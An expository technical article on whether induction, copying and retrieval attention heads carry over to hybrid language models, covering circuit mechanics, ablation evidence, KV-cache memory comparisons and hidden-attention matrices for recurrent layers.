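# Attention Heads in Hybrid Language Models: Do Induction, Copying and Retrieval Mechanisms Carry Over?

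## What are induction, copying and retrieval heads?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and some of these heads have recognisable functions. A copying head raises the probability of a token that already appears in the text. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. A retrieval head picks out the relevant passage from a long document for use in the answer.

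Researchers found these heads mostly in transformers with full attention, where each token can attend to every earlier token. Many recent open models are hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers and use layers that need less compute elsewhere. These other layers either attend only to the most recent tokens or compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Heads found in full-attention transformers may or may not exist in hybrids, and checking this requires a precise account of what each head does and the evidence for it.

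### Inside an attention head

The usual vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token position carries a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector that represents that token). Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, whatever an early layer wrote stays available to later ones unless some layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128, so heads can write to separate subspaces without disturbing each other.

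A head at position *i* computes a query from its own residual stream and compares it with a key from each position *j* up to *i*. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. With *x* for the residual stream, and leaving out a scaling factor:

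$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four weight matrices occur only in two products. The first, $W_Q^\top W_K$, is the query–key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second, $W_O W_V$, is the output–value circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. To study the two separately, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, record every attention pattern, and then fix those patterns in a second run so that only the output–value circuit can vary.

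In a copying head, the output–value circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to. To detect copying, Elhage and colleagues multiply the circuit out into a table of how attending to each token affects the logit of every token. They then check whether the table's eigenvalues are positive, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own probability. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, though they warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence and not proof. A copying head in a one-layer model attends to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the statistics of the training data, but it cannot use how the present text has gone so far.

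### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A turns up again. B is now a good guess. A single attention layer cannot get there by matching on the earlier A, because the score between the final A and the earlier B depends only on what those two positions hold, and B's position does not yet hold any trace of the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLPs solve the problem with two heads in succession:

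1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends one step back and writes A's identity into B's residual stream, in a different subspace from the one that holds B itself. The position now records both "this is B" and "A came just before".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A forms its query from A. Its key matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B's position represents A. Query and key match, and attention goes to B.
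3. The induction head's output–value circuit reads the identity of B, not the note about A, and raises B's logit.

The second step is called K-composition because an earlier head's output shapes a later head's keys. The procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on random sequences that never occurred in training.

The gap between one-layer and two-layer models is easy to reproduce. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences from the character statistics of Shakespeare, except that within each sequence, each trigger character was always followed by the same arbitrarily chosen character. After the first occurrence, a two-layer model predicted that character with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across sequences and 95% when they varied, while a one-layer model reached around 55%. In *On the Emergence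 of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) identified the circuit from the weights of a trained two-layer model with one head per layer. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to whatever the first had retrieved, and the final layer output the result. In a simplified version of the architecture, three adjustable parameters, one for each of these steps, were enough for an induction head to emerge.

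An induction head can be built in at least one other way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a "pointer-arithmetic" version in GPT-2, an older model that adds information about position to the residual stream. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Both versions behave alike, so we can't tell from a head's behavior alone what supplied the information it matches on.

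### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads account for in-context learning, by which they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that score well on both prefix matching and copying. To measure prefix matching, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and averaged each head's attention to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. The copying score, from −1 to 1, measured how much the head's output raised the logit of the token it attended to.

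They then followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the drop in loss from the 50th token in the context to the 500th jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the training curve showed a bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture to let each key blend in the previous token's key, which removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This result rules out many coincidental explanations, but it best supports a claim about the minimum a model needs to show the jump.

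Olsson and colleagues tested the causal role of induction heads by deleting attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 deletions in all, and measuring the effect on in-context learning. In small attention-only models, of up to six layers, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models with MLPs, induction heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues rate the claim that they account for most in-context learning as only moderately supported, because attention and MLP layers interact in ways that single deletions do not capture. They ran no ablations on their larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, because of the computation required. The evidence for those models is mostly correlational and uses 14 or 15 training snapshots per model, compared with 200 for the small ones. They also acknowledge that the abrupt change might be the point at which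 a model first learns to combine layers, with induction heads as one of several results.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the mechanism more directly in a replication. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced a head's real attention pattern with an idealised one based on the textbook rule, and measured how much of the effect lost by deleting the head this recovered. Attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Letting it also match on two preceding tokens recovered a further 10%.

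Induction heads in large models can do more than match repeated text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also attended to the right word when a sentence was repeated in another language, though its copying score on random tokens was only 0.20. Induction heads were in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models. Those larger models combined standard heads with local heads that see only a fixed window, so even the founding study was not limited to full attention.

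### Retrieval heads

Long documents pose a related problem, where the cue is a question and not a repeated token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test: they hid a sentence (the needle) at a random place in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head earns credit for a needle token when the model outputs that token while the head's strongest attention rests on it. The retrieval score is the share of the needle the head covers in this way:

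$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head *h* copied. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. The definition is still in use, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

The reported share of retrieval heads across four model families is under 5%, though the 0.1 threshold gives 3% to 6% depending on the model. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads pushed every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads did much less harm. As the strongest heads were masked, models first recovered only fragments of the needle, then made up fluent but false answers. Further training leaves the heads largely in place. When developers extended a model's context length or tuned it for chat, its retrieval scores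 stayed correlated above 0.8 with those of the base model. Between unrelated families the correlation was below 0.1, so each family has a small set of retrieval heads, but in different positions.

The score measures whether a head attended to the token the model then produced, not what the head's output–value circuit does. Only masking shows that such heads matter. The score also overlaps with induction, because once a model has begun to recite the needle, an ordinary induction head will attend to the next needle token, which raises its retrieval score.

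Averages also hide how much the set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored heads separately for each generated token. About 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads were retrieving at a typical step, but 238 did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number from a fixed list. This is partly a result of the procedure, which selects heads that have just attended to the right token.

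The overlap figures that Lin and colleagues report fit a fixed pool of around a hundred heads, with a different dozen active for each token and occasional heads from outside the pool. They argue instead that the active heads do not come from a moderately larger fixed pool, because overlap with the fixed ranking (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) falls from 0.35 for the top 20 to 0.12 for the top 100. But with 13 heads active, overlap with a set of 100 could not exceed about 0.13 even if all 13 belonged to it, so the measured 0.12 is close to the maximum. On either reading, a list of the top 20 leaves out many heads that are active for some tokens.

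### What ablation and transplanting can prove

Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero or its average to see what fails. A clear failure, with random ablations as a control, shows that this network needs the component for this task. An ablation without effect does not prove that a head was idle, because other heads may take over. When Lin and colleagues masked five or more active heads, four to seven heads from the fixed top 20 took up retrieval, though too weakly to keep the answer correct. Zeroing a head's output can also push later MLP layers outside their normal range and break things the head had no part in. In their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues held all attention patterns fixed, which hides most of what a previous-token head does, since it works by shaping another head's attention.

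Transplanting takes an activation or state from one run and puts it into another. For example, a researcher can run a model on A B … A and again on A C … A, then replace the induction head's final output in the first run with the one from the second. If the prediction switches from B to C, that output carries the information that decides the answer. This test is more specific than ablation, because random damage rarely produces one particular wrong answer. It does not show that the head computed the answer, since the head may only have relayed what an earlier layer found. If the prediction stays at B, information from another route may have outweighed the transplant.

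In a hybrid model, these methods have to separate three outcomes. A mechanism may persist, with heads of the same kind and wiring doing the same job at similar depths. It may relocate, for example by concentrating in the few layers that still have full attention. Or it may split across layer types, for example with a recurrent layer recording which token came before and an attention head doing the matching. The same question arises for Gather and Aggregate heads, which respectively summarise segments of text and select among the summaries, and for function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. A high prefix-matching score in an attention layer is compatible with all three outcomes. To tell them apart, researchers have to search every layer for the missing parts of the mechanism and then intervene on each part.

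## Which layers do hybrid designs use in place of full attention?

Designers replace full attention mainly because it takes a lot of compute and memory in long contexts. The replacements differ, and each changes where a copying or retrieval mechanism could be.

### Why designers leave full attention

Full attention needs more computation and memory as the text gets longer. While the model processes a prompt, each head compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. At 128,000 tokens, one head makes about 8.2 billion comparisons. To generate each new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows by one entry per token in each layer.

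Developers give the key-value cache as a main reason for their designs. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the cache's memory overhead at 60% with global attention only and under 15% with a mix of local and global layers, in a 2-billion-parameter test model with a 32,000-token context. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) similarly explains that attention layers have to read a growing cache during generation, while the recurrent Mamba-2 layers store only a state of constant size.

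The motives include accuracy as well as efficiency. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that a longer context gives attention more candidates to choose from, which can make it worse at finding distant evidence.

Recurrent layers may also add abilities that attention lacks. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, constructs a task in which a model reads *n* bits, then a position *j*, and must combine the *j*-th bit with the parity of the whole string (whether it contains an odd or even number of ones). A recurrent layer can track parity by flipping a stored bit whenever it reads a one, and attention can look up the *j*-th bit once *j* is known. A hybrid with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can therefore answer at once. A purely recurrent model needs a state of at least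 *n* − 1 bits, because the question could concern any position. A pure attention model of fixed depth must write out a number of intermediate steps that grows as a power of *n*. The proof assumes that the model stores numbers at constant precision, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them.

### How much memory each design saves

Consider an invented model with 48 layers and 32 query heads per layer. Groups of four query heads share one set of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention, so each layer has 8 key–value heads. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per layer, or 4,096 bytes, and the full cache at 128,000 tokens is:

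$$48 \times 128{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} \approx 25.2 \text{ GB}$$

Without the sharing between query heads, it would be four times as large.

For the recurrent version, suppose each recurrent layer has 16 heads, each with a state of 128 × 128 numbers. These are the dimensions in *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converts a small transformer into a hybrid. For multi-head latent attention (MLA), suppose each layer stores one vector of 576 numbers per token, as in the MLA models that *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes.

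| Design | What the model stores | Size at 128,000 tokens | Share of full cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All tokens in 48 layers | 25.2 GB | 100% |
| 5:1 local–global, window 1,024 | All tokens in 8 layers, the last 1,024 in 40 | 4.4 GB | 17% |
| 3:1 recurrent–attention | All tokens in 12 layers, a fixed state in 36 | 6.3 GB | 25% |
| MLA | One short vector per token in 48 layers | 7.1 GB | 28% |
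| 3:1 recurrent–MLA | One short vector per token in 12 layers, a fixed state in 36 | 1.8 GB | 7% |

Full-attention layers account for almost all the remaining memory use in the local–global and recurrent–attention versions. The 40 local layers together take 0.17 GB and the 36 recurrent layers about 0.02 GB, so memory use depends far more on the proportion of full-attention layers than on the choice between windows and recurrence. The local–global version uses less memory here only because it has fewer full-attention layers.

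In this example, a recurrent layer's state takes as much memory as the keys and values of 128 tokens. By the end of a 128,000-token document, that state has to represent a thousand times as many tokens. It can't store them all separately, which is why it is unclear whether recurrent layers in particular can copy and retrieve.

MLA's advantage depends on the baseline. The attention layers in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) have only 2 key–value heads of dimension 128, which makes 512 numbers per token, slightly fewer than MLA's 576.

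### Sliding windows

A sliding-window head computes queries, keys and values in the usual way but attends only to the last *w* tokens. Over a sequence of 128,000 tokens, a head with a window of 1,024 makes about 63 times fewer comparisons than a full-attention head. Information can still travel further than one window, because a later layer can move it forward from where an earlier layer left it.

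Since Gemma 2, Google's open Gemma models have used a larger share of local layers and shorter windows. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model that alternates local and global layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers per global layer and a window of 1,024, a change that did little harm in Google's tests. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the 5:1 ratio, except in the smallest version, E2B, which uses 4:1. According to a blog post, *Gemma 4* (2026), the windows are 512 tokens in the two smallest versions and 1,024 in the 26B and 31B versions. The final layer is always global, according to Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*.

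In all but the two smallest versions of Gemma 4, the global layers also reuse the keys as values, so a single projection of the residual stream serves both the query–key and the output–value circuit. An induction head, which matches on one token and copies the next, could still work if the query matched one part of the shared vector and the output matrix read another, but that vector would have to hold both pieces of information. The two smallest versions instead share cached keys and values across layers (20 of 35 layers in one and 18 of 42 in the other), so a head in these layers may match a key from a different layer.

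Other developers have used much shorter windows. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate full-attention layers with layers whose window is 128 tokens. A learned "sink" helps such designs by letting a head put little or no weight on any token when nothing in its window is useful. In Xiaomi's tests for *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), models that combined windowed and full attention and had a sink matched or beat models with full attention in every layer.

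### Recurrent layers between attention layers

Most attention–recurrent hybrids repeat a pattern of several recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The recurrent layers may be state-space layers, such as Mamba-2, or linear-attention layers, such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. These designs differ mainly in how they overwrite and discard information in their recurrent state.

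*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer, while IBM's Granite 4.0-H models have 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. Jamba, an early hybrid from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer in every eight. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 global layers that use multi-head latent attention (MLA). Both kinds of layer save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a newer model with three Kimi Delta Attention layers per full attention layer. Its developers chose this recurrent layer over Gated DeltaNet after it lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

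Google's RecurrentGemma goes further and uses no full attention. It has two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and all its attention layers are local, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Information from further back can reach the current token only through the recurrent states or by passing from window to window across successive layers.

Published ratios are easy to misread because developers count layers differently. NVIDIA counts feed-forward layers separately in its Nemotron models, whereas most other developers count each one together with the attention or recurrent layer before it. By NVIDIA's count, Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2, 23 feed-forward and 6 attention (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). Attention makes up 12% of all layers but 21% of the layers that move information between tokens. Granite's figure comparable to the 21% is 10%. A reproduction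 of the older Nemotron-H in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) has about 8% attention layers, but half its layers are feed-forward, so attention makes up roughly one in six of the rest.

### Parallel and shared attention

Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has both attention heads and Mamba heads in every layer. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of head as reading the same input in parallel. The 7-billion-parameter version has about half as many attention heads as Mamba heads, according to Tan and colleagues. Because every layer contains attention, a mechanism in such a model can't move to separate attention layers. It can still be split between attention and Mamba heads, but neither kind receives the other's output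 until the next layer.

Zyphra's Zamba2 consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, with attention blocks at intervals that share weights across depths. The 7-billion-parameter version has 81 layer positions, 13 of which include shared attention. Sharing weights reduces the parameter count but doesn't shrink the cache, because the same weights produce different keys and values at each depth. It also makes heads harder to count, because one set of weights may act as an induction head at one depth and do something else at another, depending on what the residual stream contains there. Editing the shared weights changes every depth that uses them, so testing a head's role at one depth requires intervening on its output there.

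### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek's MLA keeps full attention but stores less for each token. Each layer caches one short vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values for all its heads from that vector. DeepSeek-V3 uses MLA in every layer. Each head can still attend to every earlier token, so the number of comparisons is unchanged and retrieval doesn't have to move elsewhere.

Newer models add a selection step to reduce the comparisons. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses MLA in its 78 layers, together with a small scoring network called an indexer. For each query, the indexer ranks the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the top 2,048. According to *LongStraw* (2026), 21 layers compute this ranking and the other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selection. No head in a layer can retrieve a token missing from that layer's selection, so the indexer may do part of a retrieval head's work,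 which standard scores for attention heads would miss.

DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) merges neighbouring tokens in the cache. Some layers compress the cache moderately, then attend to the most relevant entries and a small window of recent tokens. Others compress it much more and attend to all the remaining entries. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the Flash version has 21 layers of the selective kind, each reading the top 512 entries, and 20 layers that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. DeepSeek-AI estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, the larger Pro version needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

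This is a bigger change for research on heads than MLA is. An induction head copies one particular token, but an entry that stands for 128 tokens may not preserve their order. A retrieval score that measures whether a head attended to the exact token also has no direct equivalent in these layers.

### What developers use in late 2026

The table gives the ratio of other token-mixing layers to full-attention layers, leaving out separate feed-forward layers.

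| Model | Pattern | Ratio | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Local and global attention | 1:1 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 | Local and global attention | 5:1 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4 | Local and global attention | 5:1 (E2B: 4:1) | 512 or 1,024 |
| gpt-oss | Local and global attention | 1:1 | 128 |
| RecurrentGemma | Recurrent layers and local attention, 2:1 | No full attention | 2,048 |
| Jamba | Mamba and attention | 7:1 | None |
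| Granite 4.0-H | Mamba-2 and attention | 9:1 | None |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 and attention | Between 5:1 and 6:1 | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 and attention | 23:6 | None |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet and attention | 3:1 | None |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention and MLA | 20:7 | None |
| Zamba2 7B | Mamba-2, with shared attention at 13 of 81 positions | 68:13 | None |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Mamba and attention heads in every layer | About 2:1, by heads | None |
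| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA in every layer | All full attention | None |
| GLM-5.2 | MLA with an indexer | All sparse | Up to 2,048 selected tokens |

Developers have not settled on one design. Tan and colleagues compiled an inventory of 59 releases from 14 model families up to September 2026. They found that attention designs have become more varied and that a growing share of models mix layer types. They chose the releases by hand and did not weight them by use, so the inventory is better evidence of which designs exist than of how common each one is.

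Several developers have changed their attention design more than once. Alibaba moved from full attention to recurrent hybrids in Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, then replaced the remaining full attention with a sparse version in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSeek moved from MLA to sparse attention and then to compressed caches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes its latest version, in which the first two of 40 layers use sliding windows and the rest use a revised form of compressed sparse attention. NVIDIA has kept its design, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends to 550 billion parameters.

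Recent Llama and Mistral releases still use full attention with grouped queries, and the developer MiniMax returned to it after building hybrids of linear and softmax attention. A plausible reason for returning is that full attention keeps every earlier token directly readable, whereas a hybrid depends on a few layers for exact retrieval.

Leading developers of closed models mostly do not publish their layer types. For example, the leaderboard in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the type and size of every open model it lists but leaves both blank for the top entry, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google says it designed Gemma 3 together with its closed Gemini models, which is at most a hint about Gemini's layers. Outside researchers therefore have to infer what heads a closed model contains from open models. Open models differ so much that a result from one design is weak evidence about a model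 whose design is unknown, but a result that holds across several designs is stronger evidence.

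## How can a head be found in a layer without attention weights?

A recurrent layer computes no attention weights, but its output at each token is still a weighted sum of value vectors. Researchers can derive the weights in this sum from the layer's update rule, arrange them in a matrix and search it for induction and retrieval patterns. This matrix differs from a softmax attention map in ways that affect every score computed from it.

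### Three update rules in one notation

Like attention, a recurrent layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for each token *t*. Instead of storing all the keys and values, it maintains a state $S_t$, a matrix with one row per value dimension and one column per key dimension. Plain linear attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet all write to the state and read from it as follows:

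$$S_t = S_{t-1}P_t + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ stores the value under its key, and the number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly. Multiplying the state by the query gives the output $o_t$. The matrix $P_t$ determines what survives of the old state, and this is the main difference between the designs:

| Layer | What survives, $P_t$ | Write strength, $\beta_t$ |
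|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $I$ | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ | A positive step size, computed from the token |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | A number from 0 to 1, computed from the token |

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha_t$ is a decay between 0 and 1 that also depends on the token. Plain linear attention never discards anything. Mamba-2 decays the whole state at the same rate. Its step size $\beta_t$ also sets the decay ($\alpha_t = e^{-a\beta_t}$, with a learned constant $a > 0$), so a stronger write makes the earlier state decay faster. Gated DeltaNet has separate gates for writing and decay, and it removes what the state holds under the current key before it writes. If the key has length one and $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. Kimi Delta Attention uses the same rule, but with a separate decay for each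 key dimension.

Papers on Mamba usually write $C_t$, $B_t$ and $x_t$ for the query, key and value. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a Mamba layer is nearly plain linear attention when its decay and step size are both close to 1.

Most of these layers also first apply a short convolution, which mixes the features at each position with those of the few positions before it. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, the convolution keeps a history of four positions and feeds the queries, keys and values (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond K/V Caches*).

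The convolution can act as a previous-token head for induction. In the sequence A B … A, it can put A's identity into B's key within the recurrent layer. The matrix derived below is computed from the keys and would not show this step, so a search for previous-token heads has to include the convolution.

### From recurrence to matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the recurrence of the original Mamba (Mamba-1) into what they call hidden attention. The same substitution works for all three rules above. Starting from an empty state and inserting each update into the next gives:

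$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top P_{j+1} P_{j+2} \cdots P_i\, q_i$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token *j*'s value in the output at token *i*, as an attention weight is in a transformer. In Mamba-2, it equals the dot product of query and key, multiplied by the write strength and by every decay since token *j*.

In this example, three tokens have keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$, $k_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $k_3 = (0, 1)$, and the third token's query is $(1, 0)$. The query's dot products with the keys are 1, −0.6 and 0. Every write strength is 1, and any decay is 0.5.

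Plain linear attention uses the dot products as they are. Mamba-2 halves each weight once for every later token, which leaves 0.25, −0.3 and 0. For Gated DeltaNet, the first token's weight comes from applying $P_3$ and then $P_2$ to the query. The third key is at right angles to the query, so $P_3$ only halves it, to $(0.5, 0)$. Then $P_2$ removes the part that lies along $k_2$ and halves the rest:

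$$P_2P_3q_3 = 0.5\,\big[(0.5,\,0) + 0.3\,(-0.6,\,0.8)\big] = (0.16,\,0.12)$$

The dot product with $k_1$ is 0.16. The table compares the third token's weights under each rule with the weights from a softmax over the same dot products.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Plain linear attention | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.05 |
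| Gated DeltaNet | 0.16 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.14 |

The recurrent weights can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts a token's value, which a softmax head cannot do. They also need not sum to one, so a weight of 0.3 may dominate one row and hardly matter in another.

Under the delta rule, a token's weight also depends on the keys after it. If the second key were $(0, 1)$, the first token's weight under Gated DeltaNet would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. If the second key were the same as the first, that weight would drop to zero, because the second token would overwrite the first. Under Mamba-2, the weight would stay at 0.25 in both cases. A low entry in a Gated DeltaNet matrix may therefore mean either that the query did not match the key or that a later token replaced what the earlier token had stored.

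### What counts as a head

In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the natural unit to treat as a head is a state with its own matrix $M$. The 1.2-billion-parameter version of Zamba2 has 64 such heads in each of its 37 Mamba-2 layers. In the form of Mamba-2 that Trockman and colleagues describe, however, all heads in a layer share the same queries and keys, and differ only in their decay, step size and values. These heads can differ in how far back they reach and what they pass on, but not in what content they match, so the matching half of an induction head belongs to the whole layer.

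Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 16 groups, each with one set of queries and keys. Cai and colleagues report two value heads per group in the 4B and 9B models and three in the 27B, and each value head has its own state of 128 × 128 numbers. A layer therefore has 32 or 48 value heads, which share 16 sets of queries and keys for matching.

Mamba-1 has no obvious heads. Each channel (one coordinate of the value vector) has its own decays and step size, and therefore its own matrix, but all channels in a layer share the same queries and keys. Ali and colleagues examined a small vision model with 384 such matrices in each layer, where a comparable transformer has 3 heads. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) accordingly treats Mamba-1 as having many low-dimensional heads and Mamba-2 as having fewer, larger ones.

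Other researchers merge the channels. Trockman and colleagues average the matrices over a layer because they found little variation between channels. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, count an entire Mamba-1 layer as one head. By this count, each layer of the hybrid model Hymba has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head, and deleting the Mamba head removes all the recurrence in the layer. Mamba-1.4B has so few heads by this count that the top 2% contains none. A figure such as "under 5% of heads retrieve" can therefore be compared across architectures only if the studies count heads in a similar way.

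### Induction and retrieval scores

The prefix-matching test, which uses a repeated string of random tokens, needs few changes. A researcher computes $M$ from the recorded queries, keys and gates, and averages its entries in place of attention weights. The raw entries are hard to compare across heads because they depend on the size of the layer's values. Dividing the absolute value of each entry by the sum of absolute values in its row makes heads comparable, but it also makes a head that writes almost nothing look as active as any other.

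The usual test repeats the string four times, which causes another problem in layers that use the delta rule. If a head stores "what followed A" under A's key, each repetition overwrites the last, and only the most recent copy keeps its weight. Averaging the weights over all earlier copies would then give a perfect induction head a mediocre score. Summing them avoids this.

A retrieval score uses only the position of the strongest weight, so scale matters less, but the researcher has to decide whether a large negative entry counts. The score also suits sharp patterns better, and Bick and colleagues find smoother ones in recurrent layers. Copying scores are even harder to apply to recurrent layers. In an attention head, one fixed matrix links the attended token to the output logits, but a recurrent layer has the convolution's nonlinearity and an output gate between them, so the link changes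 with the text and the researcher has to measure it by running the model.

Ali and colleagues plotted matrices from a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model next to attention maps from a transformer of similar size. They judged the two similar and saw links between distant tokens in the deeper layers of both. The plots cover only the first 64 tokens, and the Mamba plots show rescaled absolute values, which removes the sign and makes weak columns look stronger. The resemblance is a reason to look for heads in Mamba, but it isn't evidence that a particular head exists.

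### Do interpretability tools carry over?

Tools that only need the residual stream work on recurrent models with little or no change. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three of them on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent design:

- **Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same data. Adding a vector to Mamba's recurrent state also worked, though combining both methods gave less than the sum of their effects.
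- **The tuned lens** reads a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. The predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.
- **Linear probes** looked for the correct answer inside models fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These methods rely on the part of the network that both architectures share, so their success provides little evidence about heads. Paulo and colleagues note that they did not test tools for tracing circuits.

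*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested which activations inside Mamba-2.8B affect its recall of facts. In one example, the researchers ran the model on a prompt about the sport Pelé played, transplanted activations from the same prompt about Michael Jordan, and measured how far the answer moved from soccer to basketball. Over 400 facts, transplants had the largest effect at the last token of the subject's name in early to middle layers (the early site) and at the final token of the prompt in late layers (the late site), as they do in transformers. The output of the state-space component mattered only at the late site, much like attention in transformers. But no part of Mamba specialised in the early site, where feed-forward layers have the most effect in transformers.

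Sharma and colleagues also changed single facts in a model without feed-forward layers by making a small edit to one weight matrix, using a method designed for the feed-forward layers of transformers. The edit worked in a range of early and middle layers for each of the three matrices they tried, and worked best in the output projection.

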